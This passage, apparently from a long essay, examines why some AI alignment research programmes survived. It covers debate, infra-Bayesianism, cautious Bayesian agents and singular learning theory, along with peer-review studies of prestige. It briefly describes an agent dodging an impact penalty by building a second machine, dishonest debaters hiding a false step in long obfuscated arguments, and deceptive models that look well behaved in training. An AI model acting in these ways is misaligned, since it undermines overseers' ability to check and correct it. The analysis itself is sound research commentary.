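Armstrong identified a loophole in attainable utility preservation. An agent can avoid much of the penalty by building a second machine to do its work while keeping its own abilities the same. Relative reachability was also hard to compute. An exact calculation for a million states involves a trillion pairs, and a robot would face more states than that, and an agent on the internet vastly more.

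In 2026 companies deploy agents that edit files, send messages and spend money, and these agents sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. Impact measures now seem to have the potential users they once lacked, but developers mainly rely on restricted permissions, isolated test environments and requests for human approval. These safeguards are crude, but an engineer can add them in an afternoon, and they don't require a theory of what counts as a change. Language models also have some common sense about side effects, such as breaking a vase, which a robot in a grid world did not have.

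Losing a sponsor does not explain why either line of work faded. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, but the research had slowed well before then, and DeepMind grew richer throughout. Krakovna stayed at DeepMind and moved to other subjects, including testing models for dangerous abilities. Each sponsor's support consisted of a few researchers' time and some publicity, as OpenAI's had for iterated amplification.

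### Debate after OpenAI

Debate also began as a few researchers' project. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having them debate before a human judge and rewarding the winner. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that judges could supervise systems that know far more than they do.

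Chess shows why debate might work. To verify unaided that White can win from some position, a judge might have to examine every line of play. With 30 options per move and 80 moves, that is about $10^{118}$ lines. If two perfect players play the position out, the judge need only watch one game. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a written proof, and problems in PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger, by watching an ideal debate. PSPACE here describes how much a weak judge could achieve, rather than how hard planning can be, as it did for assistance games.

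The first experiment was a small one in which the judge, a program, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns revealing them, with one arguing for the true digit.

Irving left for DeepMind in 2019. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano kept studying debate with human debaters, and in 2020 they described a serious flaw, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, for example, 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not where the error is, and has a 0.1% chance of picking the false step at random. The judge then sees a long argument that nobody can refute. Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, followed by Christiano and later Barnes, so debate's inventors had all left the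 company while this problem was still unsolved.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, launched in 2023 to solve alignment within four years, might have revived the company's work on debate. But in May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. MIRI reported Leike's complaint that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) listed further departures that summer, including Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns and John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Debate research was hardly affected by the loss of its first sponsor, because the main work had already moved elsewhere.

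Much of the work on debate moved with Irving. At Google DeepMind he worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which designs debates that an honest side can win with modest computation, even if the dishonest side has far more. After Irving joined the UK AI Security Institute, the three wrote *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which deals with obfuscated arguments under an added assumption about how stable the estimates are. The institute also published a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and now helps fund outside research on such questions. Google DeepMind kept debate in its safety plans after Irving left.

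### Merit or persistence

The experimental results justify continued work on debate but don't fully explain why it has continued. A group at New York University found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had no time to read. The next year, judges of longer debates between skilled humans were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that might be wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about stories that the judges could not see. Human judges were right 88% of the time and language-model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without debate.

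Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. When the debaters could read something the judge could not, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but results on other tasks were mixed. None of these experiments shows that *training* a leading model by debate makes it more honest than training it with a reward model.

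Debate has traits that logical induction and impact measures lack. A student can test a version of it with two chatbots and a reading-comprehension quiz, and its theory suggests what to change when a test fails. This is why Wentworth, in his parable of funding, gave debate to the researcher who quickly gets small results. Timing also helped, because the fluent language models that debate needed arrived after 2018.

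But obfuscated arguments could easily have ended research on debate. They were at least as damaging as the problems with impact measures, and they appeared when the results were weakest and the founders were leaving. Irving kept working on debate at three employers, two of which gave him the standing to hire people and set priorities, while nobody did the same for impact measures.

Debate has had rather little adoption under the earlier rule, which counts only adoption outside the originators' employers and grants. Kenton's group worked at Irving's former laboratory. Khan's co-authors included staff of Anthropic, which Amodei runs. The New York University group comes closest to independent adoption, but its leader, Samuel Bowman, was also working at Anthropic by the time of the positive result. If Irving had changed subject in 2019, debate would probably still have an academic literature,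 because the experiments are cheap and the question is natural. It would be much less likely to have a place in Google DeepMind's plans or a share of British government research funding.

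## Strong formal work that lacked a large sponsor

Debate continued to have a determined champion in a senior job. Infra-Bayesianism, the cautious Bayesian agents of Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, and singular learning theory also had determined champions but, at least at first, little money. Cases like these, in which merit and sponsorship don't match, can help separate the effects of the two.

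Formalisms that lacked a large sponsor are useful as evidence only if the work is strong, and strength has to be judged by something other than survival. One sign is whether the researchers proved theorems that others can check. Another is acceptance at a demanding theory venue, such as the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, where reviewers judge proofs and novelty and mostly have no interest in alignment. A third is whether people outside the originators' circle use the proofs. This is close to measuring survival itself, so it is fairest to count only use in other fields, or use that came before alignment researchers noticed the work.

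All three are signs of good mathematics, but a theorem can have all of them and still have no bearing on a real AI system, which is what critics of this kind of work usually suspect.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. An agent in the real world can't count on that, because the world is more complicated than the agent and contains other agents. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulating them, neither simulation finishes.

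Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the behaviour of the people in the house fits only a *set* of probability distributions. A hypothesis $M$ therefore assigns to each action $a$ a set $M(a)$, and the environment may pick any distribution from it, a different one each time if it likes. The value of an action is its expected reward in the worst case:

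$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $r$ the reward.

Suppose the robot can carry a tray down either of two corridors. In the first, the chance of arriving without a spill is between 60% and 90%, depending on who is in the corridor. In the second, it is always 70%. An agent that treated every value in the range as equally likely would expect 75% from the first corridor and take it. An infra-Bayesian agent would take the second, because its worst case is 70% rather than 60%.

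The agent also has to learn which hypothesis is true. Its regret over $T$ rounds is $T\max_a f^M(a)$, the total guaranteed to someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start, minus what the agent actually earns. This standard is less pessimistic than it sounds, because more than one hypothesis can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them will earn, on average, roughly the best guarantee that any true one offers. If people in the first corridor reliably step aside, then "between 80% and 90%" is also true, and an agent with that hypothesis on its list will learn to go that way.

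For years the theory described what a learner could achieve but did not provide one that could run with a reasonable amount of computation. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, Kosoy said the general question of how much computation was needed was still "very much open". Three years later, Appel and Kosoy improved the known regret bounds for two kinds of problem, but they did not provide an efficient algorithm.

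*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave the first efficient learner for an important special case. In this setting, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. The one technical condition is that the solutions of those equations must pass through the interior of the outcome ball, not just touch its surface. The learner then runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

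The method is easiest to see in their warm-up version. The learner keeps a region of action–outcome combinations that it regards as possible. The region starts small, so even its worst cases are too optimistic. The learner picks the action with the best worst case, plays it for a block of $n$ rounds, and averages the outcomes. If the average falls inside the region, the reward was about as good as the learner had hoped, and little is lost. If it falls outside, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so only about $\log n$ of them can happen. The regret is then roughly

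$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest, logarithms aside, when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$. The final version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the region is strong enough, and this brings the rate down from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The result fails under small changes to the setting. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. It is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the best action.

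By the first two signs, this is strong work. Kosoy's paper on the same kind of problem appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Appel and Kosoy's paper appeared at COLT the same year, and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) appeared there in 2026. The ideas are less novel than the name suggests. In a forum discussion, one of the theory's developers acknowledged that the correct rule for updating such beliefs had been in the economics literature since 1993, and that the main novelty was combining it with reinforcement learning theory.

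Kosoy's work has seen little independent use. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study hypotheses that allow a set of correct answers to each question, as when a chatbot's prompt has many acceptable replies. Kosoy and Pathak call this framework close in spirit to their own. But when Pour and colleagues discuss related research, they compare their work with that of two other groups and do not mention Kosoy's. The similarity suggests that mainstream theorists find this sort of idea natural, not that they are using her proofs.

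*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of others using infra-Bayesianism. Fourteen participants in a research mentoring programme and their mentor built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with the kind of uncertainty the theory was designed for, it had lower worst-case regret than standard agents. The paper came nearly six years after the theory, and Aryal and colleagues noted that comparatively little work had turned the theory into concrete agents.

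### Kosoy's small laboratory and its readers

Kosoy had worked in software for over 15 years and was a research associate at MIRI when AXRP (2021) first interviewed her. The list of her forum posts includes an April 2022 advertisement for a mathematician and a September 2022 prize offered as a fast track into alignment research. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, she announced plans to put considerable effort into scaling up. According to a note added later, open problems ready for work still outnumber the competent researchers available.

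Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, has stayed small. When she and Appel were its only members, she asked for money on the crowdfunding site Manifund to hire a third researcher, but the request raised nothing. The request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, reports that the group had spent about $400,000 in a year. That is about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy alone gave MIRI in an average year between 2016 and 2020. The group's money came from the British agency ARIA, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and a donor lottery. Pathak was also working at the laboratory by October 2026.

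The theory has also had few readers. Abram Demski's *[Closed] Job Offering*, posted in early 2022, advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism better. Demski admired the theory, partly because it gives guarantees about decisions, while logical induction gives them only about predictions. But several people had told him they "bounced off" the existing explanations, and he suspected that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence. The mathematics draws on topology, functional analysis and measure theory. One mathematician replied that it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about.

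Demski's search led to a hire, and newer introductions exist, including *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. The original *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* uses obsolete notation, so its authors no longer recommend it to beginners. The formalism itself is difficult, but a sponsor can pay for a good textbook, so both merit and sponsorship help explain this part of the neglect.

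Kosoy blames much of the neglect of theory on MIRI's history. MIRI had pioneered this kind of research, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. She also thinks MIRI engaged too little with existing research and was poorly organised. She long felt uncomfortable writing this because MIRI was paying her, though she says it never pressured her.

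Critics have a simpler explanation: the work is too far from real systems. One early contributor to agent foundations calls it an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics with little connection to the AI now being built. Another researcher, who shares some of the theorists' doubts about mainstream work, argues that dissenters have to demonstrate their point with a real model or experiment. He thinks this is good publicity and also helps researchers avoid fooling themselves with beautiful ideas.

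The dates count somewhat against Kosoy's account. Readers were giving up on infra-Bayesianism by early 2022, about two years before MIRI turned from research to policy, though the pessimism of MIRI's leaders was already well known. Kosoy answers her critics that she starts with the simplest model in which she can prove something nontrivial, then removes the simplifying assumptions one by one. The 2026 result is a real step of this kind, because it partly answers the complaint about how much computation the theory requires. But its setting, with two balls and a linear reward, is still far from a language model, and the hardness results leave little room to generalize it while keeping the computation tractable.

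Infra-Bayesianism is a poor test of whether sponsorship mattered, because the merit and sponsorship explanations both predict what happened to it. It is strong as mathematics but weak on the traits that matter under the merit explanation, such as needing little compute and fitting existing training methods. It also had little money.

### Cautious Bayesian agents

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (COLT 2020), Cohen and Hutter also let an agent plan for the worst case over a set, but each member of their set is a complete model of the world, and they assume that one of these models is true. Cohen was then a doctoral student at Oxford. Hutter, known for AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent, was at the Australian National University and DeepMind.

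Their agent updates its models by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable ones until their combined probability passes a threshold $\beta$, and chooses the policy $\pi$ that does best in the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\beta}V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ is the set of models the agent considers, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. The agent may also hand over any decision to a mentor, such as a human operator.

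For any kind of event that has never happened, and any small $\delta$ the designer chooses, the theorem guarantees that if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent will not cause the first such event. Nobody has to tell the agent which events to avoid. The theorem assumes that the true model is on the list, and that for every model on the list there is another that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts the lowest possible reward forever.

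The proof compares a model with a pessimistic twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts disaster. Until the event happens, observations can't distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. Suppose the twin of the true model starts with a thousandth of the true model's probability. Whenever the true model has more than half of the total probability, the twin has more than 0.05%. An agent with $\beta=99.95\%$ must then include the twin and plan as though the event would be a disaster. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

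A second paper, written with Neel Nanda and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, applies similar caution to imitation. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If one model assigns 70% to turning left and 30% to turning right, and another assigns 50% to each, the learner turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%.

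Both papers easily pass the first two tests of strength. Cohen presented the imitation result on the Alignment Forum in 2021, and Christiano joined the long discussion that followed. Much of it was about how many queries the learner would need before it could rule out models that behave well only until it matters. Few other groups seem to have built on the work in the next two years. Hutter's position at DeepMind made little difference, since the company did not assign engineers to the work. There was also no obvious way to run such an agent, because it has to plan against a vast collection of possible worlds.

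Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, then took up related ideas, publishing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* with Cohen and colleagues in August 2024. The paper drops planning and estimates only how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The true probability is unknown, but if the true theory is among the plausible ones, their highest estimate is an upper bound on it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The ordinary Bayesian average is about 0.4%, but the cautious bound is 20%, so a guardrail built on it would block the action. A single overly pessimistic theory can also block a harmless action. The experiments used a toy problem in which some choices cause an explosion.

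Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. It plans to build what he calls a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and could also serve as a guardrail for other systems. The formalism changed from Cohen and Hutter's agent, which acts in the world, to LawZero's proposed predictor, which could stop someone else's agent. Such a predictor is much closer to what engineers can approximate with a neural network.

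### Singular learning theory

One way to picture $\lambda$, the measure of complexity in Watanabe's theory, is to ask how much of the space of parameters is nearly as good as the best setting. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of the settings whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

In a model with one parameter $w$ and error $w^2$, the range of settings with error below $\epsilon$ shrinks by a factor of 100 when $\epsilon$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, so $\lambda=1/2$. If the error is $w^4$, which is much flatter at the bottom, the range shrinks only by a factor of 10, so $\lambda=1/4$. A low $\lambda$ means that many settings do nearly the same thing, so the model is simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

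Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, but Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and colleagues published a practical estimator in 2023. They sample parameters near the trained setting $w^*$, favouring those with low error, and measure how much worse they are on average:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average error on $n$ examples. With a million examples, an average increase of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. Researchers call this the local learning coefficient. By tracking it during training they can look for moments when a network's internal structure changes, even if its error is falling smoothly.

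Of the three formalisms, singular learning theory has the best record of independent use. In 2010 Watanabe used the theory to derive WAIC, a criterion for comparing statistical models. Bayesian statisticians routinely use WAIC for reasons unrelated to alignment, and standard software calculates it.

Singular learning theory's path into alignment began at the University of Melbourne, where Murfet, Wei and colleagues wrote *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* in 2020. Jesse Hoogland and others explained the theory to alignment researchers in early 2023, and a workshop in Berkeley followed that June. Timaeus, the non-profit built around the theory, launched that October with grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and donors on Manifund.

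In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues followed a language model with about three million parameters through its training. Changes in the coefficient divided the training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words often follow one another, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A 2025 paper, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, linked the coefficient to how far one can compress a model before its performance suffers, and tested the link on models with billions of parameters.

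*Patterning*, by George Wang and Murfet (2026), went from measuring structure to changing it. They reweighted training examples to make a small language model develop its pattern-continuing circuit earlier or later. In a bracket-matching task, two algorithms fit the training data perfectly, and the choice of data decided which one the network learned. This method could matter for alignment, because a well-behaved model and a deceptive one may also look alike on their training data. So far the demonstrations are on small models. The theory also has a gap, since Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning and engineers train networks by gradient descent.

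### Whether money or evidence came first

| Date | Cautious agents | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | | Watanabe's book, then a criterion that statisticians adopt |
| 2020 | Theorem on unprecedented events | Melbourne paper on deep learning |
| 2021–2022 | Theorem on imitation; forum discussion | Few readers in alignment |
| 2023 | | Estimator for networks (August); Timaeus (October) |
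| 2024 | Bengio and Cohen's bound on harm (August) | Stages of training in a small language model |
| 2025 | LawZero, with about $30 million (June) | Link to compression in larger models |
| 2026 | No known product | Control over what a small network learns |

Evidence for singular learning theory came slightly before institutional support. Statisticians had used its results for more than a decade, and the estimator for neural networks appeared two months before Timaeus did. But nearly all the experiments relevant to alignment came later, and most of the researchers behind them work at Timaeus or with it. Apollo Research, a separate organisation, drew on the theory for its interpretability research in 2024. Most likely, early evidence attracted a little money, which then paid for better evidence. The sums were small compared with a laboratory's budget, so a formalism may not need a large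 sponsor once someone has turned it into a measurement that a student can run.

The order of events was different for cautious agents. LawZero's donors committed their money before anyone had shown that the method works on a large model. The theorems were already four years old when Bengio used related ideas. By then, his own interest had grown and there was general alarm about AI agents. His standing probably did more to attract the money than any result did. Use has risen since, but Cohen was Bengio's co-author before LawZero existed, so this hardly counts as adoption by outsiders. Use of the bound by groups with no link to either man would be better evidence of survival.

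Timing weakens both comparisons. Alignment gained much more money and many more people after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and almost any formalism with an active champion could have grown in those years. Governments have since joined in. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for work on how training shapes the way models generalise, the question Timaeus studies. AISI has also announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project.

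### Cheap proofs and scarce judgement

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, and Kosoy and Pathak's paper shows how a small group can use them. They proved the hardness results and the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves, then gave their accumulated notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to $\sqrt{T}$. Language models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, over many rounds of correction. Kosoy had described a shortage of competent researchers as the bottleneck in her programme, and this part of the work no longer requires paying an additional researcher.

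This should help formal work without a sponsor, since skilled labour was one of the main things sponsors provided. Models can also explain difficult mathematics at whatever level the reader likes, so the job Demski advertised in 2022 would be far cheaper to fill.

Proved theorems and accepted papers become weaker signs of strength when almost anyone can produce them. Somebody still has to decide which theorems matter. Open Philanthropy's programme officer spent 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, and at that rate fifty agendas would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

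Models are not yet much help with this kind of decision. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that had improved Kosoy and Pathak's bound, scored below chance.

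The human figure is not very comforting either. Suppose a funder looks for the best of 64 proposals with a knockout tournament, which takes six rounds. If each comparison is right 77% of the time, the best proposal wins about 21% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it wins about 5% of the time. With eight proposals and three rounds, those chances rise to 46% and 22%. Having more proofs therefore makes the best work harder to find unless judgement also improves.

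Funders may respond by relying more on the author's reputation or employer, which they can check quickly. Bengio's name could then help a formalism more than another theorem would, and a small laboratory like Kosoy's would gain little from proving results ten times as fast.

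## What studies of science show about prestige, funding and merit

If reviewers and funders rely on reputation, a famous author or employer can help a formalism without improving it. Researchers have measured this effect by changing the author's name or standing while keeping the work the same. None of the experiments described here used alignment papers, but they give some idea of how large the effect is and where it is strongest.

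### Author names in peer review

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment using a real finance paper by two authors of very different standing. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. The editor of a cooperating journal invited 3,299 people to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

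The journal received 534 reports. The fairest comparison uses the 313 from reviewers whose invitations mentioned no author, because a famous name in the invitation also affects who agrees to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" by about 3.2 compared with no name, and Inoua's name roughly halved them. Avoiding a "reject" matters a lot because the journal had published 93% of the papers it invited authors to revise. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions, although the data and conclusions were the same.

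The study's main weakness is that it tested one paper at one journal, and few pairs of researchers differ as much in prominence as Smith and Inoua. The paper was also a borderline case, since about half the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject it. An author's name probably matters less for a paper that is plainly excellent or plainly bad.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers of a conference on web search and data mining into two groups, only one of which could see who the authors were. Nearly all of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group. They used the scores from reviewers who saw no names to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers rated certain authors' papers more favourably than that estimate would predict.

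Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63, and having an author from a top university multiplied them by 1.58. For an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook, the multiplier was 2.10, enough to raise a 20% chance of a positive review to 34%. The company effect is the most relevant to alignment, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.4.

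*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that the method can also find bias where there is none. Two reviewers who saw no names agreed only weakly about the same paper (a correlation of 0.38), so their average score is a poor measure of its quality. If company papers really are better, that score captures only part of the difference, and the rest looks like favouritism. In simulations without any bias, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time could give one more than half the time.

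Reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see authors' names bid more often for papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have differed in their interests as well as in whether they could see names.

Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that there was no bias. A rough calculation from the correlation of 0.38 suggests that poor measurement alone could produce the whole company effect only if company papers were better by nearly one standard deviation. That is a large gap, so some of the effect is probably real bias.

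Two studies of computer science conferences suggest that established authors do better when reviewers can see their names. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compared 5,027 submissions from before and after the change and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* analysed 21,535 articles from 71 conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see names. Because the first study compares different years and the second compares different conferences, other differences could have contributed to these results.

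An older randomised trial fits less well. Tomkins and colleagues describe how Rebecca Blank assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who either could or could not see the authors' names. Authors from the top institutions did about equally well either way, but those from middling institutions did better when reviewers could see their names.

### Chance and quality

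Reviewers also disagree when they can't see names. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees judge the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed about 43 of them (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the experiment was repeated in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%. If both had decided at random while accepting the same share of papers, they would have disagreed about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

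The committees agreed much less about which papers deserved special presentation. One chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. The disagreement about acceptance came partly from borderline cases, though. The 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if the committees are counted as agreeing whenever one narrowly accepted a paper that the other rejected, or narrowly rejected a paper that the other accepted.

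In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the 2014 experiment, which they had run. After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, they estimated that half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, scores had essentially no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

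Researchers concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. That may be slightly too harsh, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation between scores and citations harder to detect. Citations are also a flawed measure of merit.

These results weaken the common argument that reviewers' approval shows a formalism's merit. NeurIPS accepted the assistance games paper in 2016, which shows that it met a real standard, but not that it was better than papers that narrowly missed. Open Philanthropy's decision to increase its support for MIRI after one enthusiastic review depended even more on who happened to read the work. Theory conferences may be more consistent, since reviewers can check proofs, but these experiments did not include them.

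Small differences in early luck can grow if people copy one another. To measure this, researchers would need to run the same history several times, and Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else was divided among eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Download counts in every world started at zero. The researchers used the choices of the group that saw no counts to measure the songs' quality.

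In every world where people could see the counts, the hits were bigger and the failures were worse than in the group that couldn't see them. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

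*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the displayed popularity ranking of the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Salganik and colleagues point out that their music market had no advertising, critics or conversation between listeners, so social influence is probably stronger in real markets. But a song only has to please people, and downloading one that others like takes almost no effort. An engineer who copies a training method can measure whether it works, so the music market is a poor guide to which formalisms get used in products. It is probably a better guide to citations and vocabulary, since researchers can mention an idea without testing it.

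### Status after publication

An author's standing can also change after the work is finished. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American funder of biomedical research. An appointment brings prestige and a large budget, so a scientist's later papers may actually be better. The researchers therefore looked at papers published before the appointment, which the money could not improve.

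They matched 3,636 papers by 424 appointees with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had almost the same number of citations up to the appointment. Any later difference in citations should mainly reflect the appointee's change in status.

The overall difference was small. Papers that were at least two years old gained almost nothing in the main comparison. Papers from the year before the appointment received about 24 more citations over the next ten years than similar papers by the other scientists, which averaged 68. That is a 35% increase, but Bob Grant, reporting on the version published in *Management Science*, puts the gain for such papers at 12%, so its size is uncertain.

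The effect may also be partly an illusion. The institute did not choose people at random, and its committee may have noticed recent papers that were about to become influential. The effect appears in papers less than a year old, which have hardly any citation history to match on, so the method is weakest for those papers.

Azoulay and colleagues also tried a more common method, comparing what similar scientists published after the appointment. Matching the papers by journal alone removed more than a third of the apparent advantage. Studies that match people but not their work will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of status.

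The effect was larger for scientists who were not yet well established, and for papers that covered new topics, drew on other fields or appeared in lesser journals. Azoulay told MIT News that the effect was "much more pronounced" where there was more reason to doubt quality.

A study that Azoulay and colleagues describe is closer to how alignment ideas circulate. Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack looked at draft proposals for internet standards, whose announcements sometimes replaced some authors' names with "et al.", more or less at random. Fewer people downloaded a proposal when "et al." hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one, so the name affected whether engineers opened the proposal at all.

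### Hiring and the spread of ideas

Ideas can also spread from prestigious institutions when people who work on them move elsewhere, as Irving did when he left OpenAI for DeepMind. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied this kind of spread among 5,032 computer science professors at 205 North American universities, half of whom had trained at just 18 universities.

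Morgan and colleagues followed five topics through the titles of about 200,000 papers and recorded how each topic first reached a department. In 88 of 241 cases, the topic arrived with a new professor who already worked on it. Four fifths of those moves were from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. To see how many such cases would occur by chance, they shuffled the paper titles among the professors.

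| Topic | Share of departments that gained it by hiring | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (rules for self-interested participants) | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

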